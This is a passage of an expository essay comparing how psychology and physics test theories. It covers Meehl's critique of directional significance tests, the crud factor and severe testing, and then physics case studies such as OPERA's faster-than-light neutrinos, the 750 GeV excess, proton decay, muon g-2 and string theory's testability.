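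With 50 people per group, the standard error is 0.2, so the true difference is only half a standard error. If the theory happens to predict the right direction, it passes 12.6 per cent of the time. If it predicts the wrong direction, it passes 1.6 per cent of the time. The average is about 7 per cent. With 5,000 per group, the true difference is five standard errors, and the theory passes almost every time it predicts the right direction.

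| People per group | Standard error | Passes if direction is right | Passes if direction is wrong | Worthless theory passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.2 | 12.6% | 1.6% | 7% |
| 500 | 0.063 | 47% | under 0.1% | 24% |
| 5,000 | 0.02 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | 50% |

Suppose that a physical theory predicts a value of exactly 1, and that if the theory is false, the true value is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 2. The theory passes if the measured value is within two standard errors of 1. With a standard error of 0.1, it passes on any result from 0.8 to 1.2. That is a fifth of the possible range, so a false theory passes 20 per cent of the time. With a standard error of 0.001, it passes only on results from 0.998 to 1.002, so a false theory passes 0.2 per cent of the time. A true theory passes about 95 per cent of the time with either standard error.

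The range from 0 to 2 is an assumption about which values were plausible beforehand. If the true value could have been anywhere from 0 to 4, a false theory would pass half as often. A smaller standard error still makes it harder for a false theory to pass, whatever the range.

### Likelihood ratios and Bayes' rule

The likelihood ratio of a result is its probability if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. With 5,000 people per group, a true theory that implies the right direction nearly always passes the directional test, and a worthless theory passes half the time, so the ratio for a pass is about 1/0.5, or 2. For the numerical prediction with a standard error of 0.001, a true theory passes with a probability of about 0.95 and a worthless one with a probability of about 0.002, so the ratio is roughly 480.

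Bayes' rule gives the probability that a hypothesis H is true once the evidence E is in. The philosopher Titelbaum (2024) writes it in a form equivalent to

P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / [P(E|H) × P(H) + P(E|not H) × P(not H)],

where P(H|E) means the probability of H given E, and P(H) is the prior probability, the one that H had before the evidence. An equivalent version is easier to use: multiply the prior odds by the likelihood ratio. If a theory starts with a 10 per cent chance of being true, its odds are 1 to 9. A directional success doubles them to 2 to 9, or about 18 per cent. The numerical success raises them to 480 to 9, or about 98 per cent.

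A tiny p-value in the directional test does not strengthen the support for the theory. With enough people, psychologists could reach five sigma, which particle physicists require before announcing a discovery, and the likelihood ratio for the theory would still be about 2. The p-value concerns the hypothesis that the groups do not differ in the predicted direction. Meehl complained that psychologists who would never openly confuse that hypothesis with their theory still tend to feel that p < 0.001 makes the theory almost certain.

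About nine independent directional successes would match the one numerical success, since 2⁹ is 512. Repeating the same large study wouldn't add independent successes, because a real difference has the same direction every time, whatever caused it. Replication can therefore protect psychologists against false positives without giving them much more reason to believe the theory.

Meehl also held that success becomes weaker evidence as psychological experiments improve, but this is true only under some conditions. Suppose the theory, if true, implies a difference of half a standard deviation, while unrelated influences still produce differences of 0.1. With 50 people per group, the true theory passes 80 per cent of the time and a worthless theory 7 per cent, a likelihood ratio of about 11. With 5,000 per group, the ratio falls to 2, as Meehl said. But if the true theory also implies a difference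 of only 0.1, the ratio barely changes, going from 1.8 to 2. Success loses value in the first case because the researchers ignore the size of the difference. A difference of 0.1 in a study of 10,000 people should count against a theory that implied 0.5, but it passes the directional test.

### Risky predictions and severe tests

Meehl (1978), in *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks*, used an imaginary theory of the weather to explain what makes a successful prediction impressive. Nobody would be impressed if the theory correctly predicted some rain in April, or more rain in April than in May, even with p < 0.001. If it correctly predicted rain on seven days in April, people might put that down to luck. They would take the theory seriously if it named the right seven days, and more seriously still if it also gave the correct rainfall for each. There are about two million ways to choose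 seven days out of thirty, so a guess would be very unlikely to name the right ones, though somewhat less unlikely in practice because wet days tend to cluster.

Meehl pointed out that Popper's followers and Bayesians agree about this example, though they disagree about whether evidence makes theories probable. Popper's followers would say the detailed forecast rules out more outcomes, while Bayesians would say the observed rainfall was improbable unless the theory was true.

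Mayo's standard leads to a similar conclusion without using prior probabilities. She calls a test severe if a false claim would very probably have failed it. In the numerical example, a false theory would have failed 99.8 per cent of the time, so the test is severe. The large directional test is a severe test of the claim that one group scores higher, but a poor test of the theory about why, because a worthless theory would have failed only half the time. Mayo's approach helps here because researchers must specify which claim they have tested.

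Critics of severe testing say that it neglects base rates. The philosopher Dethier lists several authors who accuse it of confusing the probability of the evidence given a hypothesis with the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. Suppose that only one in 10,000 of the theories that physicists test with the numerical prediction is true. Even after a theory passes, its probability of being true is only about 5 per cent, because so many false theories get a chance to pass by luck. Mayo does not read severity as the probability that a theory is true, and this example shows a good reason not to. The prior probability still matters to someone deciding whether to bet on a theory. Mayo (1983), in *An Objective Theory of Statistical Testing*, had already defended methods based on error rates against the charge that they are not objective.

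### Mixed results

A directional test with 5,000 people per group is much better at refuting theories than at supporting them. If everything else is in order, a true theory fails the test about once in 2,500 times, whereas a worthless theory fails half the time. A failure is therefore more than a thousand times as likely if the theory is worthless as it is if the theory is true. This is why Meehl objected to reviewers who add up successes and failures as though they were equally informative. He thought a theory with seven results in its favour and three against was doing badly.

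Serlin and Lapsley (1985), in *Rationality in Psychological Research*, replied that successful theories in physics have had many anomalies, and that by Lakatos's standards nobody has to give up a theory until a better one is available. Who is right about the seven successes and three failures depends on the auxiliary assumptions. If these are certain, the failures outweigh the successes. But suppose each test relies on a separate auxiliary assumption that has a 60 per cent chance of being true, and the result is a coin toss if the assumption is false. A true theory then passes 80 per cent of the time and a worthless one 50 per cent, so each success multiplies the odds that the theory is true by 1.6 and each failure multiplies them by 0.4. Together, seven successes and three failures multiply the odds by about 1.7, which is hardly evidence either way.

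Sixty per cent may be generous for some psychological experiments. Meehl imagined a test of whether social fear affects what people see, in which an attractive but hostile research assistant is supposed to frighten young men whom a questionnaire has identified as shy. If the result is negative, the theory may be wrong, or the questionnaire may not measure shyness, or the assistant may not have been frightening. Physicists have this problem too, but they can often check their auxiliary assumptions with well-tested physics. For example, the theory of how a cyclotron (a kind of particle accelerator) works covers much the same subject as the theories physicists test with it. A theory of social fear doesn't help psychologists decide whether a questionnaire measures shyness.

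This may explain why, in Meehl's account, theories in personality and social psychology tend to fade away instead of being accepted or refuted. One of his examples was the "risky shift", the idea that groups take more risks than individuals. In 1973 Dorwin Cartwright reviewed 196 papers on it from the 1960s and concluded that psychologists still did not know whether it was true of groups in real life.

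In *Appraising and Amending Theories* (1990), Meehl argued that a theory is worth defending against failed predictions if it has already made precise and unexpected predictions that came true. Newton's theory had done so by the time astronomers kept it despite its failure to account fully for Mercury's orbit. A theory that has correctly predicted only the direction of effects has a weaker case for being defended in this way.

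### The crud factor

Meehl (1990), in *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable*, listed ten things that distort the evidence for psychological theories. Some make good theories look bad, such as samples too small to detect a real effect. Another, which he called the "crud factor", makes bad theories look good. It is the tendency of every psychological or social variable to correlate at least slightly with every other. (A correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning that there is no linear relationship.)

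These correlations are real, so larger samples don't remove them. In 1966 the University of Minnesota gave a questionnaire to 57,000 high-school seniors about their families, schooling, plans and hobbies. Meehl and his colleague David Lykken compared 45 of the variables in pairs, and 92 per cent of the 990 comparisons were statistically significant. For example, 83 per cent of Baptist children said they enjoyed dancing, compared with 68 per cent of Lutherans. Among about 25,000 patients of each sex at the Mayo Clinic, men and women differed significantly on 507 of the 550 items in a personality questionnaire, including whether their hands and feet were usually warm enough. Meehl found some of the differences easy to explain in several ways, and others baffling.

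Meehl estimated how this affects an ordinary study. He assumed that two variables chosen at random correlate at 0.30. If researchers split people into a high and a low half on one variable, the halves will differ by about 0.48 standard deviations on the other. In the journals he leafed through, a typical study had about 37 people per group, which gives roughly a 64 per cent chance of detecting such a difference. A prediction from a worthless theory has the right direction half the time, so it passes about one time in three, far more often than the 5 per cent that the significance level suggests.

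That figure depends heavily on the assumed background correlation of 0.30, and Meehl admitted that nobody had accurate information about the average. He pointed to correlations of 0.35 to 0.40 between scales of the same personality questionnaire, but people's habits in answering questionnaires could produce part of that. If the background correlation is 0.10 instead, a worthless theory passes only about 9 per cent of the time with 37 people per group, but still passes 49 per cent of the time with 1,000 per group.

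Ferguson and Heene later tried to measure it in *Providing a Lower-Bound Estimate for Psychology's Crud Factor* (2021). They picked 15 variables with little theoretical connection to aggression from a large American survey and correlated them with delinquency. In a second survey, they correlated 14 nonsensical variables with conduct problems. Many of the correlations were significant, and some approached or exceeded 0.10. Ferguson and Heene recommended that researchers not treat correlations below 0.10 as support for a hypothesis.

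Other estimates are similar in size but harder to interpret. *On the psychometric evaluation of cognitive control tasks* reports a median of 0.13 across 198 correlations between tasks, but the tasks were all meant to measure cognitive control, so they are not a sample of unrelated variables. *Published correlational effect sizes in social and developmental psychology* reports that the middle 95 per cent of non-significant correlations ran from 0 to 0.21, ignoring their signs. Some of that is sampling error, which makes correlations differ from zero even when the true value is zero.

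No single cut-off will suit every subject. Orben and Lakens (2020), in *Crud (Re)Defined*, note that researchers often invoke the crud factor to dismiss tiny but statistically significant effects, but a real causal effect can be tiny too. The interactive web page *The Crud Factor* proposes a better approach, which is to measure the background correlations in the same data and check whether the predicted correlation stands out from them. According to its formula, if background correlations are typically about 0.1 in size, increasing the sample beyond roughly 100 people mostly measures the background more precisely. If the causal effect is also about 0.1, even the best rule for distinguishing it from the background using only the correlation will be wrong about 31 per cent of the time. Researchers can do better by changing the design, for example by assigning people to groups at random so that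 existing differences between them are not systematically related to the treatment.

### Objections to the two urns

Keuth (1973), in *On Prior Probabilities of Rejecting Statistical Hypotheses*, objected that Meehl had no basis for the figure of one half. Keuth argued that calculating how often a hypothesis will pass requires knowing how probable it and its rivals were beforehand, which nobody knows. Chris Swoyer and Thomas Monson defended Meehl against this objection in 1975.

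Meehl had anticipated Keuth's point. The probability of one half comes from labelling the groups at random and assuming that the true difference is never zero. A random guess about direction is then right half the time, however large the differences are and however often each size occurs. Keuth's point does apply to a different question, how many of the theories that pass are worthless. To answer that, one would need to know how many worthless theories psychologists test.

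Serlin and Lapsley raised a more practical objection, that psychologists deduce directions from their theories rather than drawing them from an urn. They concluded that Meehl's example was purely imaginary. But a false theory may pass more often if its direction comes from common sense than if it is chosen at random. If people's suspicions about which group will score higher are right 80 per cent of the time, a false theory based on them passes 80 per cent of the time in a large study. The likelihood ratio for a success is then only 1.25. Meehl himself treated one half as the minimum chance of a false theory passing when experiments are perfectly precise.

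### Predicting how large an effect should be

The most direct remedy is to make theories' predictions more specific. Serlin and Lapsley proposed that a psychologist who predicts a direction should also state in advance how large the difference must be to count as "good enough". Suppose the theory requires a difference of more than 0.3 standard deviations, and the researchers test against that value instead of zero. If the background difference is 0.1, a worthless theory now has almost no chance of passing, and a larger sample reduces that chance further. A true theory that implies a difference of 0.5 passes about a quarter of the time with 50 people per group and almost always with 5,000.

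The support that a pass would give the theory still depends on the crud factor. If unrelated influences produce a difference of more than 0.3 in the predicted direction for one in twenty pairs of variables, the likelihood ratio in a large study is about 20. That is ten times the ratio for a prediction of direction alone, but well below 480.

Serlin and Lapsley observed that physicists, too, need a tolerance. Few theories are exactly true, so a perfectly precise measurement would refute nearly all of them, including those very close to the truth. Psychologists can also use equivalence testing, which PsyTeachR's *Appendix D — Equivalence Testing* describes as a test of whether an effect lies within a chosen range. If they set the range by the smallest effect that matters to the theory, they can conclude that an effect is too small to matter, whereas an ordinary test would only fail to detect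 it.

Psychologists seldom state the smallest effect their theory predicts. *The testing effect for mediator final test cues*, which describes two attempts to repeat a memory experiment, notes that the original study gave no expected size for its crucial effect. Researchers repeating such a study have to guess how many people to test, and they can't say how small a result would count against the theory.

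Meehl preferred numerical predictions but accepted that most psychological theories could not yet supply them. He suggested that psychologists could instead predict a range, the order of several groups, the shape of a curve or the place where it peaks. Predicting the order of five groups is much riskier than predicting which of two will score higher, since five groups can be ordered in 120 ways. He also recommended estimating the same quantity in several ways and checking that the answers agree.

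*When the Numbers Do Not Add Up* (2021) questions whether predicting effect sizes would help, arguing that they do not exist independently of the research design that produced them and so have no bearing on whether a theory is near the truth. Effect sizes do depend on the design. Choosing more similar participants can halve the standard deviation, which doubles the effect size even though the groups still differ by the same number of points. The shift of a star's image on a photographic plate also depends on the telescope, but astronomers can use optics to convert it into an angle that does not. Psychologists usually have no such theory of their instruments, so they would need to predict an effect size for a particular questionnaire and population. Such a prediction would still be a test, because it could fail.

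In *OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and . . .* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman draws on Meehl's 1967 paper to contrast how the two fields test their models. Physicists test the model they care about, and with enough data it eventually breaks down and they learn something. Psychologists usually test a null hypothesis that nobody believes, and rejecting it tells them little except that they have enough data to estimate a bigger model. But Gelman doubts that psychologists should imitate physics, because he thinks too much goes on in a person's head for strong, physics-like models to fit. He would have them build the best models they can, expect them to be wrong, and improve them as data come in.

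A reader who commented on Gelman's post argued that what a prediction rules out matters more than whether it gives an exact number or only a direction. Physicists' predictions are often ranges, because they depend on measured constants. A directional prediction can be risky if there was good reason to expect the opposite. If a false theory had only a 5 per cent chance of getting the direction right, a success in a large study would have a likelihood ratio of about 20, as in the example with a minimum effect size.

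## How physicists vet an experimental claim

An exact prediction allows a severe test only if physicists can trust the measurement. In 1919, astronomers who already knew the rival predictions had to decide which photographic plates to rely on. Particle physicists now try to settle such questions before they see a result, and they have conventions about how much evidence a discovery needs. They catch many mistakes this way, but not all.

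### Two kinds of error

Physicists divide the uncertainty of a measurement into two parts. Statistical error is the random part, which shrinks as they take more data. Systematic error, like the one at Sobral, does not shrink, so physicists estimate it by calibrating each part of the apparatus. If the two errors are independent, the total uncertainty is √(statistical² + systematic²).

The Muon g-2 experiment at Fermilab measured the magnetism of muons, heavier relatives of the electron. *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2026) gives a statistical error of 98 parts per billion, a systematic error of 78, and an error of 22 from constants that other experiments had measured. The total is √(98² + 78² + 22²), or 127 parts per billion. Four times as many muons would have halved the statistical error but reduced the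 total only to about 95.

### Blind analysis

People tend to look harder for mistakes when a result surprises them and to stop looking when it matches what they expected. In a blind analysis, physicists therefore hide the result from themselves until they have fixed their methods. At Fermilab, the clock that timed the muon detectors ran at a secret frequency, between 25 and 75 parts per million below its nominal value. The range of possible shifts was hundreds of times wider than the final uncertainty, so nobody could tell whether the result was near the theoretical prediction. The three people who set the clock are not among the report's authors. Five teams then analysed the detector data, each with its own additional secret offset, and compared their answers only after outside reviewers had checked each analysis.

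While preparing the final result, the physicists found three corrections to their two earlier results, including one for a sign error. Together, the corrections moved those results by 50 and 98 parts per billion. Aguillard and colleagues report that the collaboration settled the corrections before it unblinded the new data, so nobody could have chosen them to make the old and new results agree.

### Five sigma and searching in many places

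Particle physicists usually reserve the word "discovery" for an effect of at least five sigma. If there is nothing new to find, random variation produces an excess that large about once in 3.5 million times, as *Higgs in a box* (2022) explains. Physicists call this probability one-sided because it counts only excesses. By the same convention, three sigma counts as "evidence", according to *Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* (2019).

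*The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) traces the five-sigma rule to searches for new particles in the 1960s. Physicists did not know what mass a new particle would have, so they looked for a bump anywhere on a graph, and often on many graphs. The more places they looked, the more likely they were to find a bump produced by chance.

The correction is simple if the places are independent. The chance of an excess of three sigma or more in any one place is 0.00135, so the chance of finding none in 100 places is (1 − 0.00135)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.87. The chance of at least one is

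1 − (1 − 0.00135)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13.

When there is nothing to find, about one in eight searches that each cover 100 places will still turn up a three-sigma excess. The chance of a five-sigma excess somewhere among the 100 places is about 1 in 35,000, which is about as rare as a four-sigma excess in a single place. Physicists call the probability of an excess at one particular place "local" and the probability of one anywhere in the search "global".

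In practice it's hard to say how many places to count. Lyons (2013), in *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma*, points out that physicists could count every plausible mass, every place in the current analysis, or every place in all the analyses by members of the collaboration. He recommends choosing before looking at the data.

A high threshold also partly protects against underestimated systematic errors. If these errors dominate and are twice as large as the physicists thought, a five-sigma effect is really a 2.5-sigma effect, which is about 20,000 times more likely to occur by chance. *Statistics for Searches at the LHC* (2013) gives a similar justification and adds that very improbable claims should have to meet an even higher threshold.

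Lyons thinks that a single threshold of statistical significance for every claim is too crude. He suggests three sigma for a process that the accepted theory already predicts, five for the Higgs boson, seven for gravitational waves and more than eight for neutrinos that travel faster than light. He also reports that statisticians distrust the tiny probabilities that correspond to these thresholds, since real errors rarely follow a textbook distribution so far from the average.

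His most striking objection is that a five-sigma result can favour the hypothesis that nothing new is happening. Suppose an experiment should record 1 event on average if there is no new particle and 10 if there is one. It records 10, which is 5.2 sigma above the background and the number expected if the particle exists. Now suppose the experiment runs ten times as long, so that the expected numbers are 10 and 100, and it records 31. This is 5.3 sigma above the background, but that count is about 100 million times more probable if the average is 10 than if it is 100. A sensible physicist would suspect that both hypotheses were wrong, or that the background estimate was wrong.

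Physicists have not always applied the five-sigma rule strictly. *Signal Significance in Particle Physics* describes how the two collaborations searching for the top quark at Fermilab judged a p-value of about 0.001 too weak for a discovery. With about twice as much data, they obtained p-values of one and two in a million, and both announced that they had observed the particle. Each result was slightly short of five sigma, but two separate detectors had found the same thing.

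### OPERA's faster-than-light neutrinos

The OPERA detector, under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, recorded neutrinos sent through 730 km of rock from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova et al., 2011) reported that the neutrinos arrived about 60 nanoseconds earlier than light would have. They appeared to travel faster than light by 25 parts per million, contrary to the theory of relativity.

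CERN made the neutrinos by firing protons at a graphite target in bursts of 10.5 microseconds, so the physicists could not tell which proton had produced which neutrino. They recorded the shape of each burst, combined the shapes, and found the time shift that best matched the result to the arrival times of 16,111 neutrino events. Surveyors measured the distance to within 20 cm, a length light covers in less than a nanosecond.

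The team analyzed the data blind, starting with out-of-date calibrations from 2006 that made the neutrinos appear to arrive 1,048.5 nanoseconds early. When the new calibrations were ready, the physicists subtracted corrections totaling 987.8 nanoseconds. That left 60.7 nanoseconds, with a statistical error of 6.9 and a systematic error of 7.4. The total error was about 10.1, so the result was six sigma from the speed of light. Adam and colleagues wrote that they could not explain it by any known systematic error, and they deliberately offered no theoretical interpretation.

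Physicists already had strong reasons to doubt the result. Neutrinos from a supernova seen in 1987 had matched the speed of light to within two parts in a billion, though at much lower energies. Andrew Cohen and Sheldon Glashow argued that neutrinos moving at the speed OPERA measured should lose energy by producing electron-positron pairs. The ICARUS team, using another detector at Gran Sasso, looked for such pairs in the same beam and found none.

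According to CERN's statements, OPERA repeated the measurement that autumn with pulses only three nanoseconds long. The physicists could then match each neutrino to a pulse, and about 20 neutrinos again arrived early. The repeat ruled out a mistake in matching the burst shapes, but it could not reveal a fault in the clocks because it used the same ones.

The main fault was in an optical cable. Adam and colleagues explain in a corrected version of their paper that an 8.3 km fibre carried time signals from a GPS receiver on the surface to the detector's master clock. In December 2011 the team found that the signal took 73 nanoseconds longer to register than it had in 2006 and 2007. The cable had not been connected properly, so less light reached the receiver and the electronics took longer to respond. This made the detector's clock run late, so the neutrinos seemed to arrive early. The team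 also found an oscillator running slightly fast, which had partly offset the effect of the cable. With both faults corrected, the neutrinos arrived 6.5 nanoseconds earlier than light would have, with a statistical error of 7.4 and a systematic error of about 8, which is consistent with the speed of light.

The cable explanation was more than an ad hoc excuse because the physicists could test it. Reconnecting the cable restored the earlier delay. They also checked the explanation using cosmic-ray muons that crossed OPERA and then LVD, a detector 160 metres away. The difference between the two detectors' recorded times had jumped by about 73 nanoseconds around August 2008 and jumped back when the team reconnected the cable. The fault had therefore been present throughout the neutrino measurements of 2009 to 2011.

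*Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector* (Antonello, Aprili and colleagues, 2012) reported an independent measurement with the short pulses. ICARUS shared OPERA's GPS link to CERN but had its own underground timing, with a separately calibrated fibre. Its seven neutrinos arrived on average 0.3 nanoseconds earlier than light would have, with a statistical error of 4.9 nanoseconds and a systematic error of 9.0. By June 2012, four experiments at Gran Sasso, including OPERA, had measured neutrino speeds consistent with the speed of light.

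The five-sigma rule could not have prevented this mistake, because it only protects against chance fluctuations. Even Lyons's threshold of more than eight sigma might not have prevented it. With unlimited neutrinos and the same systematic uncertainty of 7.4 nanoseconds, OPERA's original result of 60.7 nanoseconds would have reached 8.2 sigma.

### The 750 GeV excess

In December 2015, the two general-purpose detectors at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, ATLAS and CMS, both showed slightly more pairs of photons than expected with a combined mass near 750 GeV, about six times the mass of the Higgs boson. An unknown particle that decays into two photons would produce a bump like this. The ATLAS excess was 3.6 sigma locally, but about two sigma after physicists corrected for the range of masses they had searched. The CMS excess was weaker, and neither collaboration announced a discovery.

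Theorists responded with hundreds of papers. *The 750GeV diphoton excess* (January 2016) already listed more than 150 references. *The Significance of the 750 GeV Fluctuation in the ATLAS Run 2* (2016) lists explanations that include a composite particle, an axion, a particle associated with extra dimensions and a supersymmetric partner particle. Other physicists questioned the bump itself, and *Re-examining the significance of the 750 GeV diphoton excess at ATLAS* (2016) rechecked the statistics.

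If the excess had been real, its significance should have grown roughly with the square root of the amount of data, so four times as much data would have raised it from 3.6 sigma to about 7. By August 2016 both detectors had collected roughly that much new data, and the excess had disappeared.

Theorists had easily explained a particle that wasn't there, much as Adler had easily explained the case of a child he had never seen. The experimenters did not count these explanations as evidence for the particle. They waited for more collisions, which would test all the explanations at once, and the new data contradicted them all.

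### Proton decay

In 1974 Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed SU(5), a theory that unites all the known forces except gravity and is named after the mathematical symmetry it is based on. The theory allows quarks, the particles inside protons, to turn into particles such as positrons. Protons should therefore decay, most often into a positron and a neutral pion. For the simplest version of SU(5), physicists calculated a proton lifetime of around 10³⁰ years, with the highest estimates near 2 × 10³¹ years. The estimates varied widely because the lifetime depends on the fourth power of the mass of some very heavy particles, so a threefold error in the mass changes the calculated lifetime by a factor of 81.

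Nobody can watch one proton for 10³⁰ years, but a thousand tonnes of water contain about 3 × 10³² protons. If some of them decay, detectors around the water can record flashes of light from the resulting fast particles. In 1983, physicists using the IMB detector in an Ohio salt mine reported watching 3,300 tonnes of water for 80 days without seeing the predicted decay. They concluded that the lifetime for this decay was more than 6.5 × 10³¹ years, too long for the simplest SU(5) theory.

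Super-Kamiokande, a much larger water detector in Japan, has since removed any doubt. An early paper by Shiozawa, Viren and colleagues, *Search for Proton Decay via p → e+ π0*, raised the lower limit on the proton's lifetime to 1.6 × 10³³ years. *Search for proton decay via p → e+π0 and p → μ+π0* (2020) raised it to 2.4 × 10³⁴, using data equivalent to watching 450,000 tonnes of water for a year. A lifetime of 10³¹ years would have meant about 15,000 decays in that much water, but the physicists found no candidates. They did find one candidate for a similar decay that produces a muon, though neutrinos from the atmosphere could easily account for it.

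The limits are at 90 per cent confidence. When physicists detect no decays, they exclude any lifetime so short that they should have detected at least 2.3 decays on average. With a lifetime that short, the chance of detecting none would be at most e⁻²·³, or about 10 per cent.

Physicists could refute the simplest SU(5) theory because it predicted a maximum lifetime for the proton, rather than only that protons eventually decay. More complicated unified theories allow longer lifetimes, and physicists are still searching for proton decay. *Search for proton decay via p → e+π0π0 and p → μ+π0π0* (2026) looks for decays that produce two pions instead of one.

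### The muon's magnetism

A muon behaves like a tiny magnet, and a number called g describes how strong the magnet is. This number would be exactly 2 if the muon were alone in empty space. In quantum theory, short-lived particles constantly appear around the muon and change g slightly. Physicists measure a = (g − 2)/2, which is about 0.00116592. The Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, predicts a value for a. Undiscovered particles would also contribute to a, so a difference between the measured and predicted values could be a sign that such particles exist.

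At Fermilab, muons circled in a magnetic ring, and their spins turned slightly faster than their direction of travel. When a muon decays it produces a positron, and the most energetic positrons come mainly from muons whose spin points forwards. The number of energetic positrons therefore rose and fell as the spins turned. The physicists compared the frequency of this rise and fall with the strength of the magnetic field to calculate a, the muon's magnetic anomaly. A trolley with 17 probes mapped the field every three to seven days, about 400 fixed probes tracked changes between those runs, and the physicists calibrated the measurements with a separate water-based probe.

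An earlier experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory, in New York State, had found a value higher than predicted, and the gap eventually grew to about 3.5 sigma. *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 0.46 ppm* (2021), with Fermilab's first result, agreed with Brookhaven and was 3.3 sigma above the prediction. Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues published the final Fermilab result in *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb* (2025). Combined with Brookhaven's, it gives a measured value of 116,592,071.5 ± 14.5, in units of 10⁻¹¹. Whether this conflicts with the Standard Model depends on which prediction one uses:

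| Prediction | Value (10⁻¹¹) | Measured minus predicted | Difference in sigma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 116,591,810 ± 43 | 262 ± 45 | 5.8 |
| 2025 | 116,592,033 ± 62 | 39 ± 64 | 0.6 |

The 2020 comparison comes from *Compatibility of the Updated (g-2)_μ, (g-2)_e and PADME-Favored Couplings* (2026). The larger uncertainty in the 2025 prediction accounts for only part of the change. If the uncertainty had grown but the predicted value had stayed the same, the gap would still be about four sigma.

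The prediction rose by 223 between 2020 and 2025, and 201 of that came from one term, the effect of short-lived particles made of quarks. *Precision Muon Physics* (2026) gives this term as 6,931 ± 40 in the 2020 prediction and 7,132 ± 61 in the 2025 one. Theorists inferred the 2020 value from experiments in which electrons and positrons collide and produce particles made of quarks. For the 2025 value, they used lattice calculations, in which computers solve the equations of the strong force on a grid of points in space and time.

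The lattice calculations do not use the muon measurement, and several groups reached similar results, which is evidence that replacing the number that caused the conflict was not an ad hoc rescue of the Standard Model. The collision data had also become less trustworthy because a newer experiment, CMD-3, disagreed with earlier ones. Aguillard and colleagues explain that the theorists did not try to average such scattered results.

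In January, *Lepton Magnetic Moments* (2026) reported that the sign of new physics had disappeared, and argued that an overlooked quantum effect could largely explain why the collision data gave a different answer. In March, *BMW/DMZ calculation of the hadronic vacuum polarisation for the muon magnetic moment* (2026) combined an updated lattice calculation with collision data from an energy range where the experiments agree, and its prediction was only 0.5 sigma from the measurement. But Beltran, Conigli and colleagues, in *Higher-order hadronic vacuum polarization contribution to the muon g-2 from lattice QCD* (2026), calculated a smaller quark term and found a 4.6-sigma conflict with values based on collision data without CMD-3. Physicists now have to explain what happened in the older collision experiments, as Quanta Magazine describes in *Physicists Solve a Muon Mystery. Now, Old Results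 Don’t Add Up* (2026).

The Standard Model has therefore passed the test, but the test was less severe than the measurement would allow. The measured value is 4.3 times as precise as the predicted one, so a small contribution from unknown particles could still fall within the theoretical uncertainty. The final measurement would have differed from the 2020 prediction by more than five sigma, so the case supports Lyons's warning about systematic errors more than his suggested threshold of four sigma for this experiment. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Muon g-2 Experiment Places New Constraints on a Forbidden Property of Muons* (August 2026) reported another use of the experiment, a measurement of how unevenly electric charge is spread within the muon.

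### What makes this kind of vetting possible

In three of these cases, physicists could compare their measurement with a specific number: the speed of light, a proton lifetime or the value of a. Better measurements so made the tests harder to pass, as Meehl said they should in physics. The theorists who explained the 750 GeV bump mostly chose the mass of their new particle to fit it, so the bump was a poor test of their theories.

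Vetting is also easier because all muons have the same mass, charge and magnetism. When Fermilab checked Brookhaven's result from two decades earlier, it didn't have to account for differences in culture or age, as psychologists may when they compare groups of people. Physicists could also produce the conditions they needed. CERN changed the neutrino pulses within weeks of OPERA's announcement, and the Large Hadron Collider produced more collisions of the same kind.

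OPERA's physicists found the loose cable because they could measure the delay in a fibre without using neutrinos. Psychologists can rarely check a shyness questionnaire this directly, since they have no separate standard of shyness to compare it with.

Some branches of physics lack one or more of these advantages. Cosmologists have only one universe and cannot rerun it. Astronomers who want to repeat their observations of the 1987 supernova have to wait for another star to explode nearby. In materials physics, samples of the same material can contain different impurities. When a Korean team claimed in 2023 that a material called LK-99 was a superconductor at room temperature, other laboratories had to make their own samples, and they traced some of the apparent evidence to copper sulphide impurities.

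Even particle physicists can't always repeat a measurement fully independently. To measure the muon's magnetic moment, Fermilab reused Brookhaven's ring magnet and the same basic technique, though with a different beam and detectors. Physicists in Japan plan to measure it by another method, at first with about a third of Fermilab's precision. The heaviest particles can be studied only at the Large Hadron Collider, because no other collider reaches its energies. Comparing results from ATLAS and CMS can reveal a problem with either detector, but both experiments depend on the same accelerator and many of the same background calculations.

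## Theories that physicists pursue without a decisive test

The Large Hadron Collider can produce particles up to several thousand times as heavy as a proton. Many theoretical physicists work on ideas about far higher energies, or about regions of space too distant to see, and some have done so for decades without an experiment that could show whether they are right. Physicists therefore don't work only on theories they can test. How strongly they should believe a theory without such an experiment is a harder question.

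### What string theory and the multiverse assert

The Standard Model describes particles and every force except gravity, which general relativity describes as the curvature of space-time. Physicists have not managed to combine the two theories, and string theory is the most popular attempt. According to string theory, every particle, including one that carries gravity, is a tiny vibrating string. The mathematics requires extra dimensions, usually for a total of 10 or 11, and string theorists suppose that the extra ones are curled up too tightly for anyone to notice. Rebecca Hicks, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Penn Today that strings look like points at low energies, much as a rope looks like a line from far away.

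Physicists need higher energies to see smaller things. *Are Strings Still Our Best Hope for a Theory of Everything?* (Wolchover, 2026) gives a scale for strings equivalent to about 10⁻³³ centimetres. *Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models* (King, 2025) puts the matching energy, called the Planck scale, at about 10¹⁸ GeV. The Large Hadron Collider reaches about 14,000 GeV, which is too low by a factor of roughly 70 trillion. CERN has plans for a 90 km ring that might reach 100,000 GeV in the 2070s, which would still be too low by a factor of ten trillion.

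The other obstacle is the number of solutions. The extra dimensions can curl up in many ways, and each way gives different particles and forces at the energies physicists can reach. A common estimate is 10⁵⁰⁰ solutions, known together as the string landscape. The mathematical physicist Peter Woit, quoted in experimentalmath.info's *Data vs theory*, argues that this number probably ends any hope of predicting anything. If physicists keep only the solutions that match existing data, enough will probably remain to match almost any new result. For example, if the solutions were spread evenly over the possible values, measurements that fixed a total of 100 decimal digits would still leave 10⁴⁰⁰ solutions.

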